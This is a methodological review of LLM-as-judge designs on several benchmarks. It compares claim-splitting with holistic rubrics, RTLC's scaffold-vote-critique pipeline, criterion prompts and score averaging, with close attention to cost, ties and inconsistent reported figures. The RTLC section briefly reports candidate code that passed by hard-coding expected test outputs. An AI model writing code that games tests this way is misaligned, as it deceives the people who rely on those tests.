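| TruthfulQA | GPT-4.1 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| TruthfulQA | Gemini Flash Lite | 93.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Sonnet 4.6 | 95.0% | 89.0% | – | – |

Over all 400 rows of each dataset, the main comparisons come out as follows.

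| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | Difference in total tokens per call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, candidate-splitting against holistic | 7.25 to 15.5 points lower | 65 to 81 more | Dominated |
| ASQA, reference-splitting against holistic | 12.5 to 21.3 points higher | 28% to 29% more | Dearer, but plausibly worth it |
| QAMPARI, reference-splitting against holistic | Almost none | 63% to 69% more | Dearer for nothing |
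| TruthfulQA, candidate-splitting against holistic | 0.5 points higher with Opus 4.6, 1.0 with GPT-4.1 | 28 and 8 fewer | Slightly cheaper, sometimes better |

A design is dominated when another uses fewer tokens and is at least as accurate. Candidate-splitting was dominated on both ASQA and QAMPARI. On QAMPARI, it used 293 more tokens per call than the holistic rubric with Opus 4.6 and 256 more with GPT-4.1. Rejecting it there requires no further token matching, because a holistic judge given the same number of tokens would have some left over.

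Whether reference-splitting is worth the extra tokens on ASQA depends on the value of a correct label. With GPT-4.1, it used 116 more tokens per call than the holistic rubric and labelled 21.25 more rows per hundred correctly, or about 550 extra tokens for each additional correct label. The advantage was consistent across questions, with reference-splitting labelling more rows correctly on 84 questions and fewer on one.

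The token percentages understate the difference in price, because most of the extra tokens are probably output. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) lists GPT-4.1 at $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. A holistic call on ASQA used roughly 410 tokens, about 113 of them output, so it cost about $0.0015. If all 116 extra tokens were output, reference-splitting cost about $0.0024, or around 60% more. Even so, each additional correct verdict cost less than half a cent. These are estimates, because the author recorded total tokens and had no verified bills.

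On TruthfulQA, the advantage of candidate-splitting was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6 but not for the other two judges. With GPT-4.1 it was four rows out of 400. Missing material matters little on this dataset because the bad candidates contain false claims, which candidate-splitting checks for directly. One wrong answer was that you have to drive on the right, while the reference answer was that it depends on the country. Opus 4.6 labelled the wrong answer "unsupported" with candidate-splitting but only "partially supported" with the holistic rubric.

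Splitting both the candidate answer and the reference was 15 to 26 points less accurate than reference-splitting on ASQA's partial answers, so it did not combine the strengths of the two methods. The prompt asked for the same check of coverage, but the judge may have done worse because it had to merge two checks into one label, where a clean result on the candidate's own claims could outweigh the omissions. *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, which evaluates answers to legal questions, scores precision (whether the content is accurate and relevant) and recall (whether it covers what the reference requires) separately.

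### The holistic rubric at the same cost

The experiment has no arm in which the judge repeats the holistic rubric until it has used as many tokens as reference-splitting, so the ASQA gain could in principle come from the additional tokens. This is unlikely because reference-splitting uses 28% to 29% more tokens, which is enough for a second holistic call on about 28% of rows. A second vote adds nothing on average, so a holistic baseline with the same number of tokens would be about as accurate as a single call. This still holds if the actual price difference is 60%.

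A much larger budget would not obviously help either. If Opus 4.6 had an independent 70% chance of labelling each partial answer correctly on each run, it would need a majority vote over 15 holistic runs per row to reach the 95% that reference-splitting achieved in one call. Real errors tend to recur on the same rows, so voting would probably help less than this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite were wrong on more than half of the partial answers, so voting would make them worse under the same independence assumption.

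Repeated sampling is therefore a weak alternative here, and a better instruction might be a stronger one. The holistic prompt lists completeness but doesn't define it. A sentence telling the judge to choose "partially supported" whenever the candidate omits anything in the reference would add perhaps 20 input tokens. If that sentence closed most of the gap, the gain would come from defining completeness, which doesn't require the judge to list any claims.

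### Checks on wording and output format

A difference in scores between a single pair of prompts might be accidental, so the author wrote three versions each of the candidate-splitting and holistic prompts. With Opus 4.6 on a small ASQA sample, all three candidate-splitting prompts scored 78%, while the holistic prompts scored 88%, 94% and 94%. In each pair, the holistic prompt also used fewer tokens. The second candidate-splitting prompt scored no higher than the first, even though it told the judge to focus on "factual accuracy and completeness". Mentioning completeness was evidently not enough when the rest of the prompt directed the judge to the candidate's own claims.

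Another check gave the holistic judge the same JSON fields as candidate-splitting, but used the claim-list fields for short notes. The accuracy gap remained, so the field names alone do not explain it. However, this version still listed completeness as a criterion, so the check does not separate the effect of splitting from the effect of looking for omissions.

The author also varied the cap on output. On a small ASQA sample, candidate-splitting with Opus 4.6 scored 76% at caps of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, and the holistic rubric scored 86% to 88%. More than three quarters of the uncapped candidate-splitting outputs on ASQA were longer than 207 tokens, but the 128-token cap had no effect on the score because the verdict came first and the cap removed only text that followed it.

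A language model writes from left to right, so a claim list that comes after the verdict cannot inform it. The judge might have split the answer in hidden reasoning or in text before the JSON object, but in about four fifths of the candidate-splitting and holistic outputs, the object was the entire visible response. The experiment therefore tested the instruction to split more than written splitting, and results could differ if the judge listed the claims before deciding. Much of reference-splitting's extra compute might also be avoidable, because a judge could receive the same instruction and write only the label. If accuracy held, the gain of 12.5 to 21.3 points would require almost no extra compute.

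Other experiments suggest that it is worth controlling whether a judge gives its verdict before or after its explanation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met individual criteria. Judges that gave a verdict and then a critique were the most accurate in five of eight settings, measured against the majority vote of three stronger models. Compared with judges that critiqued first, they accepted more answers that met the criterion but also more that did not, so some of the difference was due to leniency. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports closer agreement with human raters when the judge gave its score before the explanation. Since only the scores mattered, the judge could stop after giving the score, which cut the tokens written per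 judgment from about 150 to 10.

### Requested formats and actual formats

Models don't always follow the output format, even when every prompt specifies the same one. The author's parser first tried to read the whole output as JSON, then looked for a JSON object inside other text, and finally searched for the verdict as a plain string. It recovered a valid label from every row, but some designs required the fallback steps more often than others. The whole output was clean JSON in 81% of holistic calls, 77% of candidate-splitting calls, 69% of reference-splitting calls and 67% of calls that split both. A stricter parser that counted any other output as an error would have put reference-splitting at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of its judgments.

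This problem is common. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that most models of at least 1.5 billion parameters could produce a requested JSON object, but only a few consistently returned it without extra text. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), which asked for verdicts as ordinary text, about 24% of one judge's outputs were unreadable, compared with almost none of another's. That paper recommends having the provider's software enforce the format.

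*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) examined judges whose verdict is read from the first token they would write. Changing two characters in the requested answer format moved the share of pairs with a usable verdict by 17 percentage points. A comparison of judge designs should therefore report how many verdicts the parser recovered.

### Accuracy or strictness

The full answers in the main experiment were easy for reference-splitting because they were copies of the reference and so covered every claim in it. Even a judge inclined to find something missing would rarely have been wrong. Real answers use different words and select different details, so the author also had Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answer 50 ASQA questions. Each answer appeared once in full, labelled "supported", and once in a version meant to be partial.

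| Judge | Design | Full answers | Partial answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Candidate-splitting | 34% | 54% | 44.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Holistic rubric | 30% | 65% | 47.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | Reference-splitting | 19% | 78% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Candidate-splitting | 48% | 28% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Holistic rubric | 64% | 49% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | Reference-splitting | 23% | 75% | 49.0% |
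| Gemini Flash Lite | Candidate-splitting | 66% | 37% | 51.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Holistic rubric | 74% | 49% | 61.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Reference-splitting | 36% | 76% | 56.0% |

Reference-splitting's large lead disappeared. It scored one point above the holistic rubric with Opus 4.6, 7.5 points below it with GPT-4.1 and 5.5 below it with Gemini Flash Lite. Answering "partially supported" every time would have scored 50%, about as well as reference-splitting did with the first two judges. The labels are poor, though. An answer labelled full may have omitted something in the reference, and 25 of the 100 partial versions were the full answer with an extra full stop. The results are therefore weak evidence about which design is more accurate, but they show that reference-splitting is much more likely to call an answer incomplete.

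The value of that strictness depends on how many answers are incomplete. If *s* is the share of partial answers, GPT-4.1's expected accuracy on this set would be:

- reference-splitting: 0.23(1 − *s*) + 0.75*s*
- holistic rubric: 0.64(1 − *s*) + 0.49*s*

The two are equally accurate when *s* is about 0.61. Below that share, the holistic rubric would be more accurate and use less compute. The main experiment fixed the share at one half, and its full answers were unrealistically easy.

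Strictness also matters when people disagree about what the label means. The author labelled 60 rows by hand, 20 from each dataset. These labels matched the constructed ones on every TruthfulQA and QAMPARI row, but on ASQA the author accepted nine of the ten partial answers as supported. One of the nine answered a question about when the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment. It gave the correct date, and most readers would probably accept it too, but the constructed label was partial because the reference also mentions when Congress passed the amendment.

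| Judge | Labels used | Candidate-splitting | Holistic rubric | Reference-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Constructed | 53 of 60 | 55 | 59 |
| Opus 4.6 | Author's | 54 of 60 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Constructed | 49 of 60 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1 | Author's | 54 of 60 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Constructed | 48 of 60 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Author's | 55 of 60 | 53 | 52 |

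The author's labels reversed the order of the three designs with every judge. The differences are only one to nine rows, and the one person who did the labelling may have known the constructed labels or the judges' outputs. The subset is too small to establish that candidate-splitting is better under the looser standard, though it is easy to see why it might be. When omissions don't count against an answer, a design that searches for them makes errors that a design that ignores them avoids.

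*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) supports this reading. It separated the effects of a rubric's content, its layout, the rule for combining the checks and the choice of judge model, and found that content affected strictness most. Requirements irrelevant to the task made judges stricter. A buyer therefore has to decide what the label should mean before comparing designs by accuracy per token, because the best design under one definition can be the worst under another.

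### How the conclusion changed between versions

The first version of the paper tested only candidate-splitting and the holistic rubric. The holistic rubric matched or beat splitting where completeness mattered, with less compute, and the paper advised against candidate-splitting by default. It suggested that splitting might break up the judge's reasoning about completeness, but also that the rubric's explicit completeness criterion might explain the result. The later version added reference-splitting, which was the most accurate design on ASQA. That result is evidence against the idea that splitting is harmful in itself, and the later version instead recommended choosing what to split based on what the label measures.

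The versions also treat the hand-labelled rows differently. In the first, the author changed the nine disputed labels and rescored all of ASQA. The holistic rubric still led by 84.2% to 78.0% with Opus 4.6, and the author took this as evidence that the rubric was better under both standards. But changing nine labels out of 400 can move a design's accuracy by at most 2.25 points, and the author had checked only ten of the 200 partial answers. If the looser standard applied to all 200, candidate-splitting with GPT-4.1 could rise from 16% to as much as 84% on those rows, and reference-splitting would fall from 87% to at most 13%. The later version drops this argument and reports the reversal on the 60 rows.

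Its description of the settings also changed. The first version reported a temperature of zero, which makes outputs nearly repeatable, and a cap of 256 output tokens. The run logs behind the later version show that the main runs set neither, so the providers' defaults applied. The token counts are consistent with the logs, since the median candidate-splitting output on QAMPARI with Opus 4.6 was 339 tokens, which is above the supposed cap. The first version also gave a total cost of about $350, but the later one gives no cost. Comparisons of token use should take both settings and totals from the logs.

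### Splitting the work over several calls

All of these designs used one call, so they don't show whether splitting works better when each part gets its own call, which would use considerably more input tokens.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) split the judgment by criterion. Twelve judges compared pairs of answers in seven languages for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, either in one call or in five, one per criterion. When the judges gave only verdicts, separate calls made little difference on average to agreement with human annotators. When they also had to write a rationale for each verdict, agreement was lower with separate calls for all twelve judges. Separate calls also required each judge to read every pair of answers five times instead of once.

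Lee, Delgeanu and Youssef (2026), in *SESSE*, split the judgment much further. Their method collects cases that a judge gets wrong, has the judge turn them into questions about specific qualities, and takes a majority vote over its answers to those questions. With ten questions in each of 25 groups, it needs about 282 calls per pair of answers. The table compares it with a single holistic call that reasons before deciding, using only the RewardBench pairs where the split method reached a decision.

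| Judge | Single holistic call | Split into questions | Pairs left undecided by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.5% | 93.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.0% | 82.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 69.8% | 66.3% | 21.3% |

The single call was more accurate with every judge, significantly so with the two weaker ones. Excluding the undecided pairs also makes splitting look slightly better than it is, because the holistic judge got 67% to 70% of them right. Gemini 2.5 Flash needed only two questions per group to reach its best score, but that can still mean dozens of calls. Lee and colleagues argue for the method mainly because its votes provide an audit trail, which helps to find mislabelled pairs and recurring errors. That may justify the extra calls for someone auditing a dataset, despite the lower accuracy.

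Research on fact-checking helps explain when separate checks are useful. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes earlier findings that splitting does not reliably improve verification across input lengths and models. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested one likely reason, the evidence supplied with each smaller claim. When each smaller claim came with its own evidence, splitting raised the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, by about 0.06 on one dataset. Repeating the original claim's evidence with every smaller claim barely changed the score on that dataset and lowered it by about 0.07 on another. A claim-splitting judge that passes the whole reference to every call resembles this second setup, and it uses tokens on the reference each time.

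Preparing the claims in advance saves some of this compute. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), experts write and verify a list of short assertions that a good answer to each question should contain. Three judge models then check each assertion separately against a system's answer, and the majority decides. The four-design experiment did not test this version of reference-splitting, in which the split is done beforehand. The same list can be used for every system that answers the question, whereas a judge that splits candidates must split each new answer. The checks still take many calls, since checking one answer against ten assertions requires 30.

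## A three-stage judge prompt and the baselines it needed

RTLC (Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique), a judge design that appeared in May 2026, changes the instructions, the number of calls and the decision rule all at once. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy on the 350 JudgeBench pairs from 64.6% to 78.6%. The paper also reports accuracy after each step, so each step's gain can be compared with the compute it adds.

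### The three stages

RTLC begins with a scaffold, a fixed set of instructions based on a study technique named after the physicist Richard Feynman. The judge model studies the topic, explains it as if teaching, looks for gaps in the explanation and simplifies it before giving a verdict. It does this ten times at a temperature of 0.4, which lets the outputs vary somewhat. In a last call at temperature zero, the same model reads the ten candidate verdicts, criticises them and gives the final verdict.

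One pair concerned when character evidence is admissible in a malicious-prosecution case. With the plain prompt, which asked only for a letter, the judge picked the wrong answer. Seven of the ten scaffolded verdicts were right, so a majority vote would have given the right answer, as the critique did.

| Design | Accuracy | Pairs correct | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, one verdict | 64.6% | 226 | – |
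| Scaffold, one verdict | 74.0% | 259 | +9.4 points (33 pairs) |
| Scaffold, majority of ten | 77.7% | 272 | +3.7 points (13 pairs) |
| Scaffold, critique of ten | 78.6% | 275 | +0.9 points (3 pairs) |

The plain prompt used one call per pair, so guessing would score 50%. These figures are therefore not comparable with those of Tan and colleagues, who require a judge to be consistent across both answer orders.

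### What each step cost

The author logged average token counts. The table converts them to dollars at the Claude Sonnet 5.5 rates used earlier, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, assuming no caching.

| Step | Added input tokens | Added output tokens | Added cost per pair | Cost per additional correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 245 | 5 | $0.0005 | – |
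| Scaffold | 110 | 475 | $0.0050 | $0.05 |
| Nine more scaffolded verdicts | 3,195 | 4,320 | $0.0496 | $1.34 |
| Critique | 1,200 | 700 | $0.0094 | $1.10 |

The scaffold added about 25 times as much accuracy per unit of compute as the nine extra verdicts. The later votes probably added the least for their compute. The author expects 76% to 77% accuracy from a vote of five, so doubling the votes to ten would add only about a point.

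The author's headline ratios don't match the token counts. The author reports that one scaffolded verdict uses about four times as many output tokens as the plain prompt, and the full method about 47 times as many. But the plain prompt's logged output is five tokens, so the scaffolded verdict's 480 tokens are 96 times as many, and the full method's 5,500 are 1,100 times as many. The author also gives the full method's total as about 6,500, which is 1,000 more than the sum of its stages.

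The headline multiples would be roughly right if the plain prompt wrote about 120 tokens rather than five, or if they are dollar ratios and the plain prompt read about 800 input tokens rather than 245. The logged 245 may be too low, because it amounts to fewer than 200 words for the instructions, a question and two answers, and the author describes the answers in the legal example as lengthy. Depending on which figures are right, the full method cost between about 38 and 120 times as much in dollars as the plain prompt.

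If the multiples count only output tokens, as the author labels them, they leave out the input tokens used when the judge rereads the question and both answers for each of the ten verdicts, and when the critic reads those verdicts. The author puts the critic's added input at about 1,200 tokens, but the ten verdicts total about 4,800, so either the critic saw shortened versions or the figure is too low. If the critic read them in full, the critique would cost $0.0166 per pair, as much as three more scaffolded verdicts.

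According to a chart caption, the critique adds "roughly seven extra output tokens", but the logged figure is 700. The seven is probably the difference between 47 and 40 on the chart, where each unit is a whole plain call, not one token.

The critique also takes longer than you would expect from its token count. The ten verdicts can run in parallel and take a median of 8.3 seconds. The critique then adds about five seconds. The plain prompt takes about 1.2 seconds.

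### The scaffold and the missing baselines

The scaffold's gain is too large to be due to chance. Even an interval that treats the two sets of verdicts as independent, which probably makes it too wide, runs from 2.6 to 16.2 points. The cause of the gain is much less certain, because the judge with the scaffold wrote about 480 tokens before its verdict was complete, while the other wrote five, according to the log. The comparison shows that this model judged better when it reasoned in writing, but not that teaching the topic is a better way to reason than any other.

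Part of the gain may come from the output format rather than from reasoning. The author scored any output other than A or B as wrong, and the scaffold required an easily parsed JSON object. In preliminary tests, that format alone seemed to add about three points, which would leave about 6.4 points for the teaching instructions and ordinary written reasoning combined.

Separating them would take a prompt that asks for ordinary reasoning at a similar length. The author reports no such test on the full set and gives no accuracy figure for a vote over ten plain verdicts. The abstract compares RTLC with "self-consistency", whose 77.7% accuracy comes from a vote over scaffolded verdicts. The cost chart's caption places plain voting below RTLC at every cost but doesn't give its scores.

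Voting over plain verdicts would probably have been a weak baseline anyway. When a judge writes only a letter, voting settles on the more likely letter, which a single call at temperature zero already returns. Voting over ten or even a hundred plain verdicts would therefore score about 64.6%. When the judge reasons first, different runs can take different routes to a verdict, so voting may improve on a single call.

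The more serious omission is an ordinary reasoning prompt, which the JudgeBench paper had already tested. Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 50.9% with a prompt that asked for a preference without an explanation to 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, which asks the judge to write its own answer and then analyse both candidates. That 5.7-point gain is close to the 6.4 points left for RTLC's scaffold, though the model and the scoring rule were different.

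Increasing a model's reasoning effort without changing the prompt can help even more. With the Arena-Hard prompt, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 70.6% at low effort, 76.6% at medium and 80.9% at high. The last score is higher than RTLC's 78.6% despite the stricter scoring, so a buyer with RTLC's budget should also have considered using a different model with a single prompt.

Simply asking for more words is less reliable. In *Crowd Comparative Reasoning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran several of the baselines that RTLC lacks, using GPT-4o on JudgeBench.

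| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning prompt | 66.3% |
| Instruction to reason at greater length | 63.5% |
| Evaluation plan written first | 62.9% |
| Sixteen criteria in the prompt | 66.6% |
| Majority of 16 verdicts | 68.6% |
| 16 judgments returned to the model for a final decision | 67.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues' own method | 70.4% |

The longer prompt did worse than the ordinary one, so RTLC's scaffold might well beat an equally long but badly chosen instruction. The baseline prompt also affects how large a gain looks. Measured from a prompt that already elicits reasoning, 16 votes added 2.3 points and the best method added 4.1. RTLC's 14-point gain was measured from a prompt that, by the author's description, elicited no reasoning.

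Zhang and colleagues' own method has a smaller version of the same accounting problem. It has models write additional answers to the question, compares both candidates with them, and gives 16 of the resulting judgments to the final judge. It beat the 16-vote baseline by 1.8 points, but the two methods didn't have the same token budget, because Zhang and colleagues' method also had to generate the additional answers, rewrite the judgments to remove their verdicts, and make a final call with a long input.

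RTLC did include one baseline with a single call, which added a request for self-criticism to the scaffold. It scored 70.4%, 3.6 points below the scaffold alone. RTLC attributes the drop to the difficulty of recovering from an early mistake within one chain of reasoning. However, it also estimates that this baseline produced about twice as much output as the plain prompt, while the scaffold alone produced four times as much. If both multiples are right, adding the request for criticism halved the output, and shorter reasoning could explain the lower score.

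Nobody can now fill these gaps with the same model on Anthropic's own service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet's retirement date as February 19, 2026, about three months before RTLC appeared. A new test would have to rerun every arm, including the plain prompt, on another model.

### The critique against the vote

The fairest comparison in the experiment is between the vote over ten scaffolded verdicts and the critique. Both start from the same ten verdicts, as in Mirzaei's test of choosing against counting, and the critique adds about 15% to the output tokens. At the prices above, the critique costs as much as 1.7 scaffolded verdicts, so the equal-cost baseline is a vote over about 12. The two extra verdicts would probably change the result little.

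The critique improved the score by three pairs out of 350, or 0.9 points. If the two rules disagreed on about 24 pairs, as the author reports, the 95% confidence interval for that gain runs from about −1.9 to +3.6 points. Fewer disagreements would narrow the interval but couldn't make the result significant. Even if the critic had changed only three verdicts and improved all three, three flips of a fair coin would all land the same way a quarter of the time.

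The overall scores show a net gain of three pairs, but the author's account of the disagreements implies a much larger effect. Of the 24 pairs in disagreement, the critic was reportedly right on 18 and the vote on six. The net gain would then be 12 pairs, or 3.4 points, with an interval from about 0.7 to 6.1.

The two sets of figures can't describe the same run. The rules score the same wherever they agree, so any difference between their totals must come from the 24 disagreements. The critique was right in 18 of these and the vote in six, so the critique should lead by 12 pairs, but the reported totals differ by only three. Ties and unreadable outputs can't explain the gap, because 18 and six already cover every disagreement. If the critique got 275 pairs right, the vote should have got 263, or 75.1%. If the vote got 272, the critique should have got 284, or 81.1%. The figures may come from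 different runs, or one of them may be an error. A list of the two verdicts on each pair would resolve the discrepancy. Without it, the claim that the critic was right in three out of four disagreements should carry little weight.

Repeat runs do not resolve the matter. The author ran the method with three random seeds on 100 of the pairs and reports averages of 78.0% for the critique and 77.4% for the vote. Averages of three runs on 100 pairs, rounded to one decimal place, can only end in .0, .3 or .7, so the 77.4% does not fit the description. The 73.6% for one scaffolded verdict and the 64.5% for the plain prompt do not fit it either. The reported spread between seeds is under one point for both the critique and the vote, but it leaves out variation between questions, which is the larger source of uncertainty here.

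Other evidence suggests the effect is small at best. When Zhang and colleagues returned 16 judgments to GPT-4o for a final decision, it scored 1.4 points below a plain vote on JudgeBench. Its average over five benchmarks was 76.9%, against 76.7% for the vote. A critic might still be worth the extra compute because it leaves a written rationale that someone can audit, which is one of the author's reasons for recommending it in high-stakes work.

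The method's remaining errors also limit what a better critic could achieve. The author inspected the 75 pairs that RTLC still got wrong and attributed about a quarter of them to code that looked correct but hard-coded the expected test outputs. All ten candidates made the same mistake on these pairs, so neither a vote nor a critique had a correct verdict to choose. The author suggests letting the critic run the code. It is unknown whether such mistakes are concentrated in particular subjects, because the paper's chart of accuracy by category does not show measured results. The author constructed its values from JudgeBench's category sizes so that they would average to the overall scores.

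## Adding a criterion and averaging eight scores

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested two changes to a judge that are much simpler than RTLC's three stages. One adds a single sentence of criteria to the judge's prompt, and the other averages several scores for each answer. Both raised accuracy, but the gain from averaging depends heavily on how the experiment treats ties, and the cost of averaging depends on how the provider bills.

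The experiment used 1,753 four-answer examples from RewardBench 2, leaving out the Ties domain. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10 in a separate request, and the answer with the highest score won. When the judge scored each answer several times, the answer with the highest mean score won. If two or more answers shared the top score, the example counted as wrong, even if the correct answer was among them.

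Lail and Markham switched off the models' built-in reasoning. Under the RewardBench 2 prompt, the judge still had to write a short explanation before giving a score, and a temperature of 1.0 let both vary from run to run. The added sentence depended on the example's domain. For mathematics, the instruction was to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. For safety, it was to consider whether the answer appropriately refused harmful requests. Lail and Markham fixed the wording before collecting data, so the results could not have influenced it.

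| Design, with GPT-5.4 as judge | Accuracy | Cost relative to one score |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7% | 1.0 |
| One score, with criterion | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Mean of eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Mean of eight scores, with criterion | 83.6% | 5.3 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about two points on either side of each estimate. Content filters blocked slightly different examples under each design, but restricting the comparison to 1,710 shared examples barely changed the results.

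### Two prices for eight scores

Eight scores cost five times as much as one, rather than eight times, because Lail and Markham requested them together. A parameter called `n` makes the interface return several completions of the same prompt, and the provider charges for the input only once. Let *I* be the input cost and *O* the output cost of a single score, both as fractions of the baseline cost. Then

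*I* + *O* = 1.0

*I* + 8*O* = 5.0

Subtracting gives 7*O* = 4.0, so *O* is about 0.57 and *I* about 0.43. Sending eight separate requests would raise the cost to 8(*I* + *O*) = 8.0 without caching, because the input would be billed each time. The expected accuracy is the same either way, because the judge draws eight independent completions from the same prompt.

The difference grows with the length of the input. If input made up 90% of the cost of a call, eight completions from one request would cost only 1.7 times as much as one. The ratio also depends on which tokens are counted. GPT-5.4's output tokens cost six times as much as its input tokens, so the cost shares above imply that the judge wrote about two tokens for every nine it read. Eight scores therefore use about 2.3 times as many tokens as one if all tokens count equally and the input is counted once, but eight times as many if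 only output tokens count.

A buyer can get the lower price only if the provider offers such a parameter. Otherwise, caching may recover some of the saving if the prompt is long enough to qualify, but RewardBench 2 examples average only about 576 tokens.

Lail and Markham also report accuracy for every number of scores from one to eight. The formula gives the costs for two to seven scores, and the same calculation works for GPT-5.4 mini, whose prices are 30% of GPT-5.4's.

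| Scores averaged | GPT-5.4 | Cost, requested together | Cost, requested separately | GPT-5.4 mini | Cost, requested together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.7% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 64.8% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 77.3% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 73.0% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 78.4% | 2.1 | 3.0 | 74.8% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 80.1% | 3.3 | 5.0 | 77.1% | 0.8 |
| 8 | 81.5% | 5.0 | 8.0 | 79.2% | 1.2 |

The second score alone added 5.6 points with GPT-5.4, more than half the total gain. A second score helps where a second vote would not, partly because two whole-number scores can average to a half, which breaks ties between answers.

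### What the criterion added

Adding the criterion seems to help more than spending the same amount on extra scores. It raises the cost to 1.1 times the baseline. At that cost, linear interpolation between one score and two gives about 72.7% without the criterion, two points below the 74.7% with it. The lead is also about two points with eight scores. The criterion's roughly 25 input tokens would add less than 0.02 to the cost multiple, too little to explain the increase. The judge probably wrote slightly longer explanations when it had a criterion to discuss.

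With a single score, most of the gain came from mathematics, where accuracy rose by 12.0 points, and safety, where it rose by 3.3. The changes in the other three domains were within the noise.

Two things limit how far this result carries over. The experiment used the benchmark's own domain label to choose each sentence, but a judge in ordinary use would have to classify the question first or read all five sentences every time. The sentences also resemble the rules that determine which answer is correct. For example, in the Precise Instruction Following domain, the correct answer is the one that meets an explicit constraint, and the sentence was an instruction to check the constraints. As with completeness in the claim-splitting experiment, some of the gain comes from telling the judge what the label means. That is a good way to improve a judge, but someone has to know what the label means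 and write it down for each new task.

The gain was also smaller with Claude models. Adding the criterion to eight averaged scores raised accuracy by 0.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.0 with Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 2.1 with GPT-5.4. Sonnet's accuracy on mathematics fell from 89.0% to 75.3%, or about 25 of the 183 examples, while its accuracy on precise instructions rose from 52.9% to 59.6%. Lail and Markham conclude that their gains generalise across providers. The evidence supports this well for averaging but much less for the criterion, which they tried in only one wording.

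### Ties counted as errors

Ties fell from 20.4% of GPT-5.4's examples with one score per answer to 4.5% with eight. Every tie counts as an error, so a method will gain accuracy just by breaking ties, even at random.

A user who needs to pick one of four answers can break ties at random without extra compute. Lail and Markham don't report accuracy with random tie-breaking, but an upper bound can be calculated from their tie rates. In the most favourable case, every tie is between two answers and one of them is correct, so a random pick would be right half the time. The last column below shows this upper bound, calculated from the published figures on the assumption that the tie rate covers all ties for the top score.

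| Design | Correct | Tied | Wrong without a tie | Upper bound with random tie-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 71.7% | 20.4% | 7.9% | 81.9% |
| One score, with criterion | 74.7% | 17.4% | 7.9% | 83.4% |
| Eight scores | 81.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 83.8% |
| Eight scores, with criterion | 83.6% | 3.2% | 13.2% | 85.2% |

Random tie-breaking could add up to 10.2 points to the baseline without extra compute, bringing it to 81.9%, about level with the reported accuracy of averaging eight scores. Breaking the eight-score method's ties the same way would shrink its lead over one score from 9.8 points to 1.9. The true lead is somewhere between these figures, because some ties involve three or four answers or exclude the correct one. When the single-score judge picked a winner, it was right 90% of the time, so the correct answer was probably among the tied ones in most ties.

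The third column also shows this problem. Averaging reduced ties by 15.9 points, but only 9.8 of those points became correct verdicts. The other 6.1 became wrong ones, which nearly doubled the share of examples where the judge clearly preferred a wrong answer. About 62% of the examples that stopped being ties were judged correctly, which is better than chance, but by less than the headline gain suggests.

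Lail and Markham count ties as errors to avoid rewarding judges that fail to tell answers apart. This is defensible, because a tie is a failure if the purpose is to measure discrimination. But they describe their baseline as the standard RewardBench 2 protocol, which scores ties differently. Malik and colleagues noticed that judges often give several answers the same rating, so they award half a point for a two-way tie, a third for a three-way and a quarter for a four-way. If the correct answer is among those tied, this equals the expected score from breaking the tie at random.

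Averaging seems to help less when the baseline already breaks ties at random. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values, and two thirds of the pairs of similar answers tied. In a pilot on 500 prompts, averaging five scores reduced ties for first place from 99% to 29% but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. In Lail and Markham's experiment, averaging five scores gained 8.4 points. The two experiments also used different judges, questions and reference labels, so tie handling is only one possible reason for the gap.

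Some methods that use less compute might break ties better than a coin toss. If an interface reveals the probability of each possible score, a probability-weighted mean gives a fractional score from a single completion. The judge can also compare the tied answers directly. Landesberg examined 3,662 pairs that had received equal scores although the reference labels preferred one answer, and direct comparison agreed with the labels 78.5% of the time. With GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts, however, comparing all six pairs of answers used 2.4 times as many tokens as scoring the four answers and recovered less than half as much of the available improvement. None of these experiments tested scoring every answer once and then comparing only those that tie for first.

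### Small models and the cost–accuracy frontier

Smaller models gained more from averaging. Going from one score to eight added 9.8 points for GPT-5.4, 14.4 for GPT-5.4 mini and 19.1 for GPT-5.4 nano. Lail and Markham give no tie rates for the two smaller models, so it isn't clear how much of those models' larger gains came from having more ties to break.

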